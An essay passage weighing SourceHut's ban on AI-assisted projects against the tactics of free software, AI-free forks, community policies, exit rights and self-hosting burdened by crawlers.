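One departure and one arrival aren't enough to tell whether SourceHut has lost customers because of the rule. The company could find out by comparing last autumn's new and cancelled subscriptions with those in earlier quarters, and could publish the result in its overdue annual report.

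### Is keeping AI out bad tactics?

Danny O'Brien, a blogger who is enthusiastic about AI, criticized the free software movement as a whole rather than either host. He called setting up a "cordon sanitaire" against AI "bad tactics" and said free software developers should "adopt, adapt and add AI to the mission".

Four days later, Danny (2026), in *Forks and Spoons*, gave a practical reason. When a project splits over AI, the side that uses AI can copy anything the AI-free side writes, but the AI-free side has sworn not to take AI-written code. The AI users can probably also add features and fix bugs faster. Danny compares the AI-free side to Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, who once reimplemented on his own every feature the company Symbolics added to its proprietary software. He calls that kind of fight exhausting and unsustainable.

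DeVault's fork of Vim starts from an old version and adds selected fixes from later ones. If more of Vim's new fixes involve an LLM, his volunteers will have fewer they can use and will have to write more themselves.

The argument is weaker against SourceHut as a host. Its rule covers original work, so a project there can probably still build on AI-assisted libraries from elsewhere. Programmers who object to AI can therefore use SourceHut without giving up everyone else's code, which the developers of an AI-free fork may have to do.

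But the rule has another tactical drawback. SourceHut complains that private corporations control LLMs, and one remedy would be for free software developers to build good tools for models that anyone can run. *Histomat of F/OSS* (2026) argued in January for reclaiming LLMs instead of blocking crawlers and withdrawing from the big forges. Ronacher also thinks that LLMs, used well, can take power away from large companies. SourceHut won't host such tools, so people trying to make AI less proprietary have to do so elsewhere.

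Free software supporters disagree about whether this approach could succeed. In a discussion on Software Freedom Conservancy's social media site, one participant defended using "the tools of the oppressor against the oppressor". Another objected that generative AI moves the means of production from developers to the owners of the models. That objection applies mainly to proprietary models.

One can also share SourceHut's fears but doubt its method. Cecile (2026), in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, argued that AI risks terrible harm but that nobody can boycott it out of existence. A ban by one small host can't end AI, though DeVault didn't promise that it would.

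Danny admits that he might be wrong about which side will do better, and thinks the movement should "try both". That is fairly close to a defence of SourceHut, because if nobody knows which approach will serve free software best, it is useful to have some hosts that exclude AI and others that welcome it. His argument would count against SourceHut mainly if most other hosts copied its ban.

### A place to work without AI

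SourceHut wants to provide a platform where people who share its concerns can "work and find community". Some of them are clearly tired, including a maintainer of Surfer, a program for viewing signals in chip designs. *The Horrors Persist but So Do I… For now* describes the maintainer's experience at a conference that used to be a place to get excited about other people's projects. One presenter assumed that everyone now used LLMs. The maintainer ended a talk by encouraging other sceptics to keep resisting, then spent much of the conference defending that position.

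The same maintainer had just pushed through a ban on LLMs in Surfer after a long and frustrating dispute with the other maintainer, and the ban will probably split the project. A host's rule can spare new projects this argument, because the people who join them know the policy from the start. It would not have helped Surfer much, because whoever lost the argument would still have wanted to leave.

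Other groups have set different limits. Librecast (2026), a networking software project, wrote in November that "we don't want to work with people who must use LLMs". It compared using an LLM to buying a small ivory pendant. The buyer didn't kill the rhino and can't bring it back, but the purchase funds the trade and may make other people want a pendant.

SourceHut is milder, since it allows private use. BSD Cafe, an online community for users of the BSD family of operating systems, is milder still. Members can still discuss AI there, but Marinelli announced in September that they should not promote it, because "there must always be another choice".

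BSD Cafe is a place where people talk to each other, but a code host is much less of a community because most customers deal mainly with the people on their own project's mailing list. They could work on SourceHut for years without noticing that a stranger's project there used a coding agent. Any project on any host can also set its own ban on AI. SourceHut's rule adds a default that contributors can know in advance, and it assures customers that their subscriptions don't help pay for projects that openly use AI. This may matter a lot to people who object to AI on principle, but it matters less to a maintainer who only wants to stop receiving bad patches.

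More than 50 people have signed Human Emacs, a declaration that they are prepared to maintain an AI-free version of the text editor Emacs if the GNU project accepts LLM-generated contributions to the original. Such a version would suit SourceHut well. The declaration already has a repository there, although there is no evidence that the ban attracted it.

In *Human fear in Emacs*, a critic of the declaration reports being downvoted and flagged as a troll for disagreeing with it in online discussions. The critic felt outnumbered by people who oppose LLMs, whereas the Surfer maintainer felt outnumbered by people who use them. Posts like these are good evidence of how their writers feel, but not of what most free software developers think.

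### How much does the right to leave help?

SourceHut's customers can leave with most of their data and even run their own copy of the platform, so SourceHut doesn't control their work and can only refuse to host it. But the freedom to leave doesn't show that the rule is wise, because a host could use it to defend any rule.

Danny credits this "right of exit" with preventing destructive fights among free software developers. In 1997, for example, some developers of the compiler GCC were unhappy with how the project was going and started a fork. Two years later, the original developers conceded, and the fork became the official GCC.

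Leaving is much easier for people who have prepared for it. Wernick set up his own server to copy every change to other forges, so he can move on if SourceHut disappears. A customer who had done the same could leave over the AI rule without much trouble, at least for the code.

SourceHut suggests self-hosting to the projects it excludes, and this used to be normal. Ronacher recalls running his first open-source projects on servers he controlled. But Wernick closed the public side of his own server after eight years because he didn't want to spend his time fighting AI crawlers. *Thank you, AI* (2026) describes how crawlers overwhelmed a public git server that had run since 2011. Its owner gave it up and made the copies on large forges the official ones. Crawlers therefore also make it harder for excluded projects to host themselves. These projects can install the same defences as SourceHut,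 but this adds to their volunteers' work.

A self-hosted project may also lose contributors. Maganti, who has run a private forge for years, wouldn't use it for a project that needs help from strangers, because most people won't create another account to report a small bug. This is less of a problem for projects leaving SourceHut, because their contributors already work by email and could move to a new mailing list. These projects also lose less visibility than projects leaving GitHub, where many more programmers might come across them.

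Some newer forges try to make moving less disruptive. In *The forge we deserve*, Bojlén (2026) recommends Tangled, where people can keep their repositories, issues and comments on a server they run themselves. A central site collects everyone's data so that visitors can search it in one place, and anyone can set up a rival site that uses the same data. If SourceHut worked like this, it could stop showing AI-assisted projects on its own site, and those projects could appear on another site without their owners moving anything.

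Other attempts have more problems left to solve. Maganti notes that Forgejo's plan to connect separate sites into one network is still experimental. Radicle copies repositories directly between users' computers, but people must install its software before they can contribute.
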